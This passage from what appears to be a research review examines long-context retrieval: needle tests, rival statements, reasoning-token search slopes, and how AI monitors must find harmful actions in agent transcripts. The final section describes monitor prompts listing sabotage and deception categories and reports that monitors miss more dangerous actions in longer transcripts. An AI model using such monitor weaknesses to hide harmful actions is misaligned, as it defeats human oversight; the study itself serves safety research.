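NoLiMa only weakly supports the claim that standard needle tests measure the detection of odd text, because its control changed the question but not how much the needle stood out. The difference in accuracy therefore measures how much shared words help. If models picked the oddest sentence, changing the question would not have affected accuracy.

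The results even count against a strong version of the salience explanation. Most early-2025 models could not find the NoLiMa needles in long texts by their oddness alone, but they could when the needles shared words with the question. The needles may not have been very odd, though. A sentence about where Yuki lives is fairly ordinary among snippets of books, and the haystack changes subject every few hundred words anyway. A sandwich recommendation stands out more among essays on start-ups, so a model might find it even without shared words.

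Some models that compress their input score almost perfectly on a common needle test, in which the needle assigns a "magic number" to a word. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) attributes these scores to salience. But the question in such a test also repeats much of the needle, 57.1% of its words by Modarressi and colleagues' measure.

NoLiMa shows that a high score on a standard needle test can depend on words shared between the question and the needle, and that a model with such a score may be much worse at finding the same sentence by its meaning. The difference was large at 32,000 tokens for the models of early 2025. It was small or absent for the best later models on the easier needles, but that result doesn't show how they would do when the link between question and needle is less obvious.

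To learn whether salience helps when shared words are missing, a tester could put the same NoLiMa needles into novels and legal contracts and ask the same questions about both. A remark about Yuki's vegan diet would be much odder in a contract. If the tester removed competing passages from both haystacks, better results with the contracts would suggest that models use oddness when the question's words don't lead them to the needle.

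## Needles among similar statements

NoLiMa removes from its haystacks almost all text that a model could mistake for the answer. Real documents are full of such text. A contract may state five different notice periods, and a shared folder may hold six versions of a budget. Finding the right one resembles a conjunction search, in which every distractor has some of the target's features. Similarity theory predicts that such a search will be hard.

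### What a near-copy costs

The softmax formula shows how much attention a few similar statements could take from a needle. Suppose the needle scores 12 and each of 30,000 filler tokens scores 0. (To keep the arithmetic simple, the needle counts as one token.) Its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12} + 30{,}000} \approx 84\%$$

If the text also contains three near-copies that score 12, the needle's share falls to

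$$\frac{e^{12}}{4e^{12} + 30{,}000} \approx 24\%$$

Each near-copy receives as much attention as $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, filler tokens. Without near-copies, the filler would have to grow to about 518,000 tokens to reduce the needle's share as much as three near-copies do. Less similar statements have a smaller effect, and three that score 8 instead of 12 would leave the needle with 81% of the attention.

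These numbers are invented, but they suggest that accuracy should depend much more on what a text contains than on how long it is.

### The same length with different contents

Liu tested this prediction on five open models with between 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each text contains a needle such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The text ends with a question about the river's code, followed by the opening words of the reply, so the model has to continue with a number. Liu recorded the probability of the correct number and the attention mass on the needle, averaged over the eight heads that attended to the needle most when it stood alone.

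For each needle, Liu built several texts of the same length, with the needle in the same place, and changed only what surrounded it. One version had neutral filler (random numbers, random words or a single repeated sentence). Another had competing statements of the same form as the needle, giving codes for nouns picked at random from a list of 51. A third hid the filler from the model's attention, which matters for the dispute about length discussed below.

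Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B got at least 96% of answers right with neutral filler at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but only 11% to 21% with competing statements. Three of the other models also did well with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

Liu also measured how much the surrounding text lowers the probability of the correct number. The loss is the natural logarithm of the factor by which that probability falls. At 32,000 tokens, the median loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.004 with random numbers and 4.76, a factor of about 117, with competing statements.

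Because the nouns are random, some of the competing statements give a different code for the same river. These conflicting statements cause most of the drop in retrieval performance. The table covers texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and its last two columns show how much of the variation in loss each measure explains.

| Model | Mean loss without a rival | Mean loss with at least one rival | Explained by attention mass | Explained by length |
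|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.175 | 1.812 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.020 | 2.238 | 58% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.022 | 1.381 | 41% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.058 | 2.796 | 35% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.344 | 3.239 | 45% | 8% |

Accuracy was 97% to 100% without a rival and 25% to 52% with one or more. Liu added to some texts up to five statements that shared only the needle's form, and the number of these statements explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss. This result applies only to short texts, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

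Liu concludes that context rot (a model's loss of accuracy as its input grows) is "a competition for attention" in retrieval. The needle's attention mass predicted this loss much better than input length did, including between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, where attention mass explained 32% of the variation for Qwen2.5-1.5B and length explained 2%. For that model, the loss stayed near zero until the needle's attention mass fell to about 35%, then rose steeply.

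The comparison puts length at a slight disadvantage, because length varied only fourfold in the main analysis. Liu also measured attention mass in the same run of the model that produced the answer, and did not alter the attention to see whether the answer would change. In texts without rivals, where there was little loss to explain, attention mass explained only 2% to 10% of the loss. The strong overall relation between attention mass and loss therefore mostly reflects whether a text contains a rival.

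### Conjunction search or contradictory evidence

If the needle gives a code for the river, a statement that gives a code for the lake has the same form, but a model can still find the needle by the word "river" alone, much as people find a red letter among green ones. If another statement gives a second code for the river, both match the question, so even a perfect search would return both, with no basis for choosing between them.

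Suppose a model finds all the statements about the river and treats them alike. With $n$ rivals, it gives each code a probability of $1/(n+1)$, so its loss is $\ln(n+1)$. The table compares this with the loss Liu measured for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

| Rivals in the text | Measured loss | Loss if the model finds every code and can't choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
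| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

Even a model that searched perfectly would therefore have about half of the measured loss. The rest may not come from bad searching either, because a model that arbitrarily prefers one statement has a higher average loss than a model with no preference. If a model always finds both of two codes but gives 90% of the probability to the later one, and the needle is the earlier one half the time, its average loss is 1.2. The attention results are ambiguous in the same way, because a model that finds both statements will divide its attention between them.

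Models do have arbitrary preferences of this kind. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three contradictory statements about an invented country in texts of about 7,000 tokens. In one example, each statement named a different capital (Fyrundell, Zequarith or Dralveth), and the models had to say what the capital was. In free answers from ten models, 83% of replies gave just one of the names. Repeating a statement made models more likely to choose it, and some models also favoured particular names or positions. But in a preliminary run with 50 texts, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually declined to choose, so they had evidently found more than one of the statements. Liu's prompt doesn't allow that response because it breaks off just before the number.

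To separate search from contradiction, a tester could ask for all of the river's codes, since a model that lists every code has found every statement. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail versions of both designs that grew out of *RULER* (2024), a set of tests that extends the plain needle test. The multi-key task, which corresponds to the design with codes for other things, hides four "magic numbers" for four different words and asks for one of them. The multi-value task hides four numbers for the same word and asks for them all, so the statements that would be rivals in Liu's test are all correct answers.

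Neither task is a true conjunction search. In one, some statements would give the codes of other things and others would describe other properties of the river, such as its depth, so that only the needle combined "river" with "code". No single word would identify the needle, and no other statement would contradict it. An AI monitor's task is closer to this, since routine steps can resemble a harmful one without contradicting it.

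### Competitors that differ in one detail

Chroma came close to this design with its question about the best writing advice from a college classmate. Each of four competitors failed to answer it for a different reason:

| Advice | Best advice? | From a college classmate? | Still the narrator's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle: write every week | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competitor 1: write every day | Yes | No, from a professor | Yes |
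| Competitor 2: write each essay in five styles | No, the worst | Yes | Yes |
| Competitor 3: write each essay in three styles | Yes | No, from a high-school classmate | Yes |
| Competitor 4: write each essay in four styles | Yes | Yes | No |

At least two of the competitors share each of the needle's details, so no single detail identifies it. A model has to check the combination, as people do when they look for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. When the haystack consisted of research papers, the needle and its competitors were all out of place, so a model couldn't pick out the needle by its salience either.

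Chroma used a needle that models generally found at every input length, then added either one competitor or all four at random positions. One competitor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Competitor 3 lowered accuracy the most when the surrounding text was research papers, and competitors 2 and 3 appeared most often in wrong answers. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to report finding no answer, while GPT models often confidently gave a competitor's advice.

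The harm grew with the length of the text, although the number of competitors stayed the same. The softmax example doesn't predict this. With 30,000 filler tokens, the three near-copies reduce the needle's share of attention by 60 points (from 84% to 24%), but with 100,000 they reduce it by only 40 (from 62% to 22%). A threshold like the one Liu found could explain the difference. Competitors may bring the needle's share close to the level where answers start to fail, so that extra filler does more harm.

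### The first tenth of the competitors

*The First Drop of Ink* provides the most detailed evidence on how the amount of competing text affects retrieval. Each text contains one passage that answers a question, and the rest is a mixture of hard and weak distractors. The hard distractors are Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question but that don't contain the answer. The weak ones are either random Wikipedia passages or the sentences about grass and sky from the passkey test. The proportion of hard distractors varies while the length of the text stays fixed.

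At 128,000 tokens, accuracy dropped sharply as the share of hard competitors among the surrounding passages rose from 0 to 10%, and much less as it rose from 10% to 100%. In one set of questions mixed with the grass-and-sky filler, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy came from the first 10%. If every competitor reduced accuracy equally, the figure would be 10%. But 10% of the passages is still about a hundred, so this doesn't show the effect of a single competitor.

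The paper's explanation starts from the softmax formula. Let $p$ be the proportion of hard competitors, $a$ the total pull of the surrounding passages if they were all weak, and $b$ the total if they were all hard. Leaving out the question and instructions, the answer's share of attention is

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b}$$

Because $b$ is much larger than $a$, this curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. In the paper's illustration, the passage with the answer scores 9, each hard competitor scores 8 and each weak one scores 1. With 100 competitors, the passage with the answer gets 97% of the attention if none are hard, 21% if ten are, and 3% if all are.

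Attention scores inside Llama 3.1 8B fit the assumption. In the heads most involved in retrieval, the passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 above the grass-and-sky filler but only 2 to 3 above the hard competitors. On average, a token from a hard competitor received about 340 times as much attention as a filler token. If the formula is right, sharpening the model's attention should help, because it favours the highest score. But when the researchers did this by dividing all the scores by 0.9, accuracy got worse. They suggest that the model had not learned to work with altered attention. The evidence for the explanation is therefore still correlational, although the failed test doesn't refute it.

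Search programs that match meaning may find harder competitors than keyword search does. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) built HaystackCraft, a test that surrounds the articles needed for an answer with the other articles that a search program ranks highest in all of English Wikipedia. All 12 models tested this way did worse as the texts grew to 128,000 tokens. For 11 of the 12, articles chosen by meaning did more harm in the longer texts than articles chosen by shared words. The articles appeared in each program's ranking order, so the position of the relevant ones may have contributed to this difference. Re-ranking the articles using Wikipedia's links improved results by up to 44%.

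HaystackCraft also shows how a model can create its own distractors. In another experiment, eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to rewrite the question and search again before answering. Suppose a model has to name the continent of the country that contains Luahoko, which is in Tonga. If it picks the wrong country, its next search will fill the haystack with articles about that country. Extra rounds generally lowered performance, and no model reliably improved when it could decide when to stop.

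### Whether length hurts by itself

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion to Liu's. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and coding, and inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question. They separately checked whether the model could recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays inserted, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24 points.

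They then replaced the essays with blank spaces to reduce the distraction. This lessened the harm for Llama and Mistral 7B but didn't eliminate it. Finally, they hid 30,000 tokens so that the models could attend only to the problem and the question, but left the gap in the position numbering. The models still lost between 8 and 50 points, depending on the task.

Liu replies that hiding text is not a fair way to add length, because models are never trained with such gaps and the gap itself might do the harm. In the river task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while the same filler did not lower it when the model could attend to it. This is a strong objection to using hidden text as evidence about retrieval, but it is weaker for other tasks. On general-knowledge questions with 4,096 added tokens, the same model scored 53.9% with hidden neutral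 filler and 57.5% with visible neutral filler, compared with 59.1% without filler. It scored 36.0% with visible blank spaces, so some kinds of added length do hurt, and Liu accepts this.

The reply also has little bearing on the experiment with visible essays. In one of Du and colleagues' tasks, the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them. Within about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 59 points from 96%, while its ability to recite the problem fell by 8 points. But reciting all 50 values doesn't require the model to pick the right three, and the other 47 compete with them as in a multi-key test. Length may have made that choice harder, in which case "perfect retrieval" overstates what the model did.

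The two studies mostly measure different things. Liu's task ends when the model finds a number, while Du and colleagues' tasks require the model to use what it finds. Their remedy, which is consistent with this difference, was to have Mistral 7B recite the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays, its score on arithmetic problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Large commercial models were more robust. On the task with 50 variables, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still scored 100% with 30,000 blank spaces.

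Two filtering experiments in *The First Drop of Ink* make it harder to attribute all lost accuracy to competition, even in question answering. Both used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and started with 131,000 tokens. One removed only hard competitors, cutting them from about 102,000 tokens to about 21,000 by the time the text was down to 47,000. The other removed only random passages, keeping all of its roughly 26,000 tokens of hard competitors. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both. If hard competitors took hundreds of times as much attention as random passages, removing the random ones should have made almost no difference.

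The two strategies gave different results only when the text was cut further, to 27,000 tokens, and almost no hard competitors remained in the first experiment. Results were then better in that experiment. So adding competitors mattered most when there had been few or none before, and shortening the text helped when plenty of competitors remained. Liu's claim that added length does little harm may hold for repetitive filler and a simple question but not for 100,000 tokens of assorted Wikipedia passages.

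### One of eight identical requests

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the test behind OpenAI's long-context scores for GPT-6 Astra, avoids contradictory evidence. LLM Stats' leaderboard page *OpenAI-MRCR* explains that the user repeats one request in an artificial conversation. For example, the user might ask for a poem about rain eight times and finally ask for the third poem. All eight poems are genuine replies, so the model has to match both the request and its place in the order.

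This is also the test on which the newest models have improved most visibly. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March, gives scores for the version with eight requests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. Six months later, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on that same range. At least one current model can therefore tell a few nearly identical items apart in a very long text, which it could not do by relying on salience or shared wording.

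However, there are only eight candidates. The wording of the request narrows the search to those eight exchanges, and the model then only has to work out which is the third, much as people who know that the 2 is purple can ignore digits of other colours. Making the rest of the conversation longer adds filler without adding candidates. To measure something like a search slope, a tester would keep the length at, say, 500,000 tokens and raise the number of identical requests from eight to 80 and then to 800.

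## Whether AI models search as people do

Psychologists measure a search slope by adding items to a display and timing the answers. Since 2024, researchers have shown similar displays to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Coloured letters let the experimenter control exactly how many items there are and which features each one shares with the target, though they are very different from documents such as contracts and budgets.

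### Pop-out and conjunction displays

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on images with 4 to 50 distractors. In the pop-out task, the models had to say whether there was a green shape among red circles. In the conjunction task, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. All four were perfect at the pop-out task, however many distractors there were. In the conjunction task, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and much less often with more.

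Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the binding problem, the difficulty of tracking which features belong to which object. A model that represents "green" and "L" separately can reuse both for new objects, but it may also join the green of one object to the shape of another. People make the same mistake when their attention is overloaded. To test the idea, the researchers had models describe scenes containing sets such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which can lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. Models made the most errors in the scenes with the most such sets.

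Two details make the models' search results hard to compare with what people see at a glance. The prompts told the models to describe each shape before answering, so some errors may have come from writing a long list. The conjunction task also required telling Ls from Ts, while the pop-out task required only telling colours apart.

In one control that bears directly on salience, the colours changed from image to image, and models had to say whether all the shapes were the same colour or one was an "oddball". The pop-out result held for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so in simple images a model could detect the odd item without knowing its colour in advance. Ordinary needle tests do not test for detection without such advance knowledge.

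In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which quarter of an image contained a target, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o located a digit in a unique colour 85% of the time, and adding distractors, up to 99 of them, did not lower its accuracy. Its accuracy did fall with more distractors when it had to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, all of the same colour, or a digit defined by both colour and shape.

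Burden and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on same-coloured digits with at most 49 distractors. Training on a hundred examples improved its accuracy substantially, even on larger displays, but not to the level of pop-out searches. The improvement carried over to finding a T among Ls but not to searches for a combination of colour and shape. They also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.2 90B and found that it resolved pop-out searches in earlier layers than conjunction searches, which suggests that the harder search takes more steps even within a single pass through the model.

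### The same displays for people and models

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed the same images to 1,250 people and three small Google models. The models answered without written reasoning. The target was a solid yellow square, or a yellow cube in the three-dimensional scenes, among 4 to 256 items. In one condition, the square was among yellow circles, so only shape distinguished it. The models did well in that condition and worse on conjunction searches, so difficulty with shapes can't by itself explain the difference.

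Models made the most errors in the conditions that took people longest, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across 18 conditions. But a display with similar, varied distractors may be hard to search by any method.

One comparison suggests that people and models use different methods. In the basic conjunction search, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. Another version replaced some of each with blue circles. This made the display more varied, and the models did worse. People found this version easier, probably because they looked only at the yellow items, and there were now fewer of them (43 instead of 65 in a display of 128, including the target). The models could not discard the blue items and look again at the rest.

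People and models also differed on displays without a target. People took longer on most of these and were more accurate on them. In the basic conjunction search with 256 items, the models wrongly reported a target in more than half of the displays that lacked one, but missed at most 9% of targets. In the hardest three-dimensional condition, they missed up to 79% of targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models give a default answer when a display is too complex. Their figures are averages over three models from one company, so the default may vary between models.

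### Reasoning tokens in place of reaction time

Models that reason in writing can reason for longer about a harder display. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, used the number of reasoning tokens a model writes before answering as a stand-in for reaction time. A model that checks items one by one should write more tokens as a conjunction display grows, but not as a pop-out display grows.

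The target was a red T. The other letters were black Ts in the pop-out displays, and red Ls and black Ts in the conjunction displays. Each display had 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, and half of the 400 images contained no target. Each model received an image and a one-line yes-or-no question. For comparison, Wick used about 76,000 human trials from data published by Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz.

Every model scored 100% on the pop-out displays. On conjunction displays with 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50% and o4-mini 54%, about what guessing would give. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% without written reasoning and 98% with it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then among the leading models, also scored 98%. Nearly all the errors were misses, so GPT-4o must have answered "no" to almost every large conjunction display, whether or not the red T was there.

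In the pop-out displays, no model's effort rose by more than half a token per added letter. The table gives the slopes for the harder searches.

| Search | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, people | 9.2 ms per item | 25.7 ms per item |
| Conjunction, GPT-5.5 | 4.98 tokens per item | 2.94 tokens per item |
| Conjunction, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 tokens per item | 0.07 tokens per item |
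| T among Ls in one colour, GPT-5.5 | 3.8 tokens per item | 12.5 tokens per item |

GPT-5.5's effort rose steadily, and its average effort correlated at 0.73 with human reaction time across 16 combinations of task, display size and target presence. The slopes for Opus 4.8 are much less informative because that model sets its own amount of reasoning and typically wrote about five tokens per display.

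A display with more letters also has more small shapes to make out, which could take effort even without any searching. To test this, Wick blurred the images while keeping the layout and colours. If making out the shapes took most of the effort, the sharp originals should have needed the fewest tokens. GPT-5.5 used as many tokens on them as on mildly blurred versions, or more, and its effort rose again only when the letters were smears a few pixels wide. This result rests on GPT-5.5 alone, because Opus 4.8 wrote too little for its effort to be informative.

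Wick also considers whether models simply write more about busier images. The pop-out displays are evidence against that, since they had just as many letters but didn't raise the token count, although their letters were less varied.

In the conjunction search, both leading models spent more tokens per added letter when the target was present than when it was absent, the reverse of the human pattern. They may have used those tokens to confirm and locate a T they had already found, and stopped early when they found none. But GPT-5.5 followed the human pattern when all the letters were black and the target was a T among Ls. Its slope was 3.3 times as steep without a target as with one, compared with about 2.8 times for people in the coloured conjunction search. Perhaps colour gave GPT-5.5 a quick way to rule out a red T, and without it the model had to go through the letters. Testing this would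 require the model's reasoning on individual displays.

Zhang and colleagues cite Wick's reversal as similar to their own and suggest that the pattern holds across types of model. The T-among-Ls result weakens that suggestion. The two reversals also differ in kind, since Wick's models rarely reported a T that wasn't there, while Zhang's often reported a yellow square that wasn't there.

A last experiment used tilted and vertical bars. A tilted bar pops out for people, so they should easily see that a set of vertical bars contains no tilted one. This was the hardest case for both models. GPT-5.5 got every answer right but used far more tokens than in the opposite case (a median of 241 against 69). Opus 4.8 hardly reasoned and got 51 of 100 right, often reporting a tilted bar that didn't exist. The same difficulty appeared as effort in one model and as errors in the other, so a token count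 is of little use without the accuracy beside it. (The two questions also used different words, "tilted" and "vertical", which may have contributed.)

### What a token count measures

There is fair evidence that models write more when a problem is harder for people. MIT News describes research at MIT that found this across several kinds of problem. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the length of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response time within a task, and 0.97 across seven tasks.

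Critics reply that reasoning length may be a habit acquired in training, citing long passages of reasoning about 2 + 2. Hu and Wang tested this with two open models from OpenAI on arithmetic of varying difficulty. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens on the harder problems, so length isn't just a habit. However, raising the models' effort setting from low to high barely changed how much they wrote about arithmetic. Wick proposes repeating the visual experiments with equal reasoning budgets, but a budget that only sets an upper limit would not make two models search equally hard.

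Errors also affect the token count. Wang (2026) reports in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that reasoning models use more tokens on a problem when they get it wrong than when they get it right, while people spend less time when they get it wrong. Token counts could therefore rise with display size merely because larger displays produce more errors. That can't explain much of GPT-5.5's slope, since the model was right 98% of the time even with 32 letters.

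A slope of five tokens per letter also isn't evidence that each check takes five tokens. The Decoder reports a test of ten reasoning models on pairs of problems combined into one. None of the models used an amount of reasoning equal to the sum of what the two problems took separately. The reasoning needed to check 32 letters may likewise not equal the sum of 32 separate checks.

### The nearest text versions

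Nobody seems to have published a direct text version of the pop-out and conjunction displays that uses the same features in both and varies the number of items. The closest experiments each lack part of this design.

*Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (2026) includes a true conjunction task in text. Each scene describes four objects, one for every combination of two colours and two materials, so no single property identifies any of them. Given the full descriptions, two Qwen3 models answered 98.6% and 100% of the questions correctly. But the number of objects never varied, so the results don't show how performance changes with it.

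The odd-sentence task in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* comes closest to a text display with one salient item. But the text is very short, and the odd sentence isn't meant to pop out, because the instructions for writing the task call for an anomaly that takes careful reading to detect.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, did vary the number of items. They gave models a list of ten-digit keys, each paired with a random number, and asked either for the key paired with an exact number or for the key whose number fell within a given range. In both cases one entry was correct, and nothing made it stand out. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly.

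| Entries in the list | GPT-4o, exact number | GPT-4o, range | Gemini 1.5 Flash, exact number | Gemini 1.5 Flash, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 38% | 100% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 5% | 94% | 0% |

With up to 100 entries, finding an exact number looks like pop-out, although the number is no more unusual than its neighbours. The model could pick it out from the question alone. Finding a number within a range looks like inefficient search, even though it involves only one property, because the model has to compare each entry with the range.

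Written reasoning removed the difficulty only when it covered every entry. With 100 entries, telling GPT-4o to think step by step without checking each one raised its accuracy from 38% to 47%. Telling it to judge the entries one by one raised its accuracy to 100% and lengthened its answer from about 12 tokens to about 1,500.

That is roughly 15 tokens per entry, close to the 12.5 tokens per letter that GPT-5.5 used when there was no T among the Ls. GPT-5.5 may have been listing letters without being told to. In the coloured displays it used five tokens per letter, which seems too few to list every letter but might be enough to list the red ones. This is guesswork, since the models and the tasks differ.

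A direct text version of a visual search test would be simple to build. Each line of an inventory could name a colour and an object, with one green valve among red valves and green pumps. In the pop-out condition, the green valve would appear among red valves only. The tester would leave the target out of half the lists and record the model's accuracy when it answers without reasoning, then the number of tokens it uses when it reasons. The tester would have to add filler to keep the total length constant, because length has its own effect. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people took longer on longer problems (a correlation of 0.67), and the researchers had to remove this effect before comparing people with models.

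### Set size, features and glances in a document

Set size is easy to count in a display, where every item is a candidate. For a question about notice periods, the set size of a long document could be its 100,000 tokens, its 4,000 or so sentences, or the five sentences that state a notice period. Liu's experiments support using the smallest number, since rival statements did far more harm than neutral filler. Which passages count as candidates also depends on the searcher. A model that only matches words has to consider every passage containing the word "notice", including one about a notice board.

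The idea of a feature, such as colour or orientation, is harder to apply to AI models. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) points out that it is unclear how parts of Treisman's theory, such as the use of goals to guide attention, would work outside vision. In practice, a property can still be called a feature for a given model if the model, without written reasoning, can find the one item that has it equally well in a list of any size. GPT-4o met this standard for an exact number in lists of up to 100 entries but not 1,000, and did not meet it for a range even in lists of ten.

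A single forward pass, in which the model processes the input once and produces one token, is the counterpart of a glance. Every token of the question can attend to every earlier token in parallel, but the number of layers (80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama) limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence. Each token of written reasoning adds another pass that can build on the previous ones. Rereading a passage or calling a search tool goes further because it brings selected text back into the input, much as a person moves their eyes to look again.

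But a transformer has access to a whole page in one forward pass, while a person who glances at the page gets the gist and perhaps a few words. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, and in Zhang's experiment they did best with targets near the centre, whereas the models' errors hardly depended on location.

Models that compress their input come closer to keeping only the gist of it and losing the exact words. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested models that combine attention with a compressed running memory. The models were given a list of related words and then asked whether another word had been on it. The complete Qwen3.5-4B never falsely recognised a related word. With only its compressed memory, it falsely recognised 87% of the related words and 10% of the unrelated ones.

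Reasoning also works differently on text and images. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) found that models did worst on the visual tasks that took people longest. They argue that the models reason by writing text, not by inspecting the image again. Consistent with this, models counted overlapping shapes better when each had its own colour, which lets a model refer to each shape by name as it reasons. A model can quote any passage of a document word for word, so it should be better at reasoning its way through text than through an image. Results from visual displays may therefore understate what models can do with documents.

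Binding also differs between images and text. In an image, a model has to work out which colour belongs to which shape, whereas the phrase "green valve" already links the colour to the object. But documents often separate the two, for example by naming a valve on one page and giving its colour on another. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways models might reconnect them. If a text says that Ann ordered pie and Tim ordered jam, a model asked what Tim ordered could use Tim's place in the sequence, the name "Tim", or a pointer that leads straight to "jam".

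The analogy with visual search fails most seriously when the meaning of a passage depends on other parts of the text. In classic visual search displays, a searcher can judge each item separately, because a T is a T whatever letters surround it. But a contract clause may seem harmless by itself when a definition 40 pages earlier changes what it covers. A reader who checked every clause once, in isolation, would miss the problem.

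### What genuine search would be

Because a model can compare a question with every passage in parallel, checking one item at a time can't be what defines search. A better definition starts from the result. Suppose a text consists of passages $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the question sets a condition $\psi$, such as "states the notice period for the London lease". A genuine search returns the passages that meet the condition:

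$$\{x_i : \psi(x_i) \text{ is true}\}$$

If a model picks passages only by how much they stand out or how closely they match the question, it will return one whether or not that passage meets the condition, even when no passage does.

A model's behaviour can show whether it is searching. If it is, a new question about the same text should lead it to a different passage. Near-misses that meet only part of the condition should not mislead it, and if the target is removed, it should answer that there is none. Its accuracy should also hold up as the number of candidates grows, though it may need more written reasoning. A model can meet these standards for some conditions but not others, or with up to 100 candidates but not 1,000, so search is a matter of degree. Kamradt's test has one question, no near-misses and a needle in every text, so it does not test any of these behaviours.

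A model that searches should represent the condition it is looking for separately from the items and apply it to them. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found something of this kind in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. When the model has to find the fruit in a list, a small number of attention heads carry a query that amounts to "is this a fruit?" The researchers copied that query into a second prompt, where the task was to find a vehicle in a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the second list in 86% of cases. The transfer usually worked even when the first list had no fruit in it, so the heads were carrying the condition and not a particular answer.

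The model also depended on these heads. Disabling 79 of them, less than 2% of the total, cut its accuracy at picking out the right item from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. The only fruit in a list doesn't necessarily stand out, because the list may also have only one vehicle and one animal. The heads find the fruit in parallel, so the search might well have a flat slope, even though the question determines which item the model picks. A flat slope in text therefore doesn't prove that a model relied on salience.

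The evidence has limits. The lists had only a handful of items, and the heads hardly worked for conditions based on sound, such as rhyme. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" made the model look for either one, but a conjunction search requires an item that meets both conditions.

When the question came before the list, the model mostly used another method, marking each item as a match or not while reading it. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved the mark to a different item, the model chose that item instead. Both methods apply the condition to the items, so both count as search.

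In most visual search experiments, participants report only whether a target is present. Disabling the heads that the researchers had identified barely affected Llama's performance on that kind of question, and it still answered 98.6% correctly. Llama apparently uses one mechanism to detect whether a list contains a fruit and another to pick the fruit out, so a test of one ability may be a poor measure of the other.

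## What an AI monitor has to find in an agent transcript

A monitor's task is more like a visual search experiment than a needle test, because the target may be absent. The monitor also usually isn't given an exact question, reads a text full of passages that resemble the target, and has to make a judgement instead of quoting the text.

### Categories of harm in place of a question

*Classifier context rot*, a post on research from Anthropic's fellowship programme, outlines a prompt similar to one that Anthropic uses to monitor transcripts. The prompt lists categories of harm, such as sabotage, deception and weakening security, describes legitimate activity that the monitor should not flag, and asks for a verdict of true or false. It doesn't name a particular action or file. (The post is mainly about length, and reports that leading models miss more dangerous actions in longer transcripts.)

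A category leaves many borderline cases undecided. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, measured how this affects accuracy on single tool calls, so the models had no long text to search. Beno's company makes a product that checks agents' actions against rules. The models judged each call against 23 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. When each rule was a one-sentence definition, a model called Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of the hazards but flagged 30.6% of the harmless actions. When the rules also included examples of what they do and don't cover, it caught 98.2% of the hazards and flagged 4.8% of the harmless actions.

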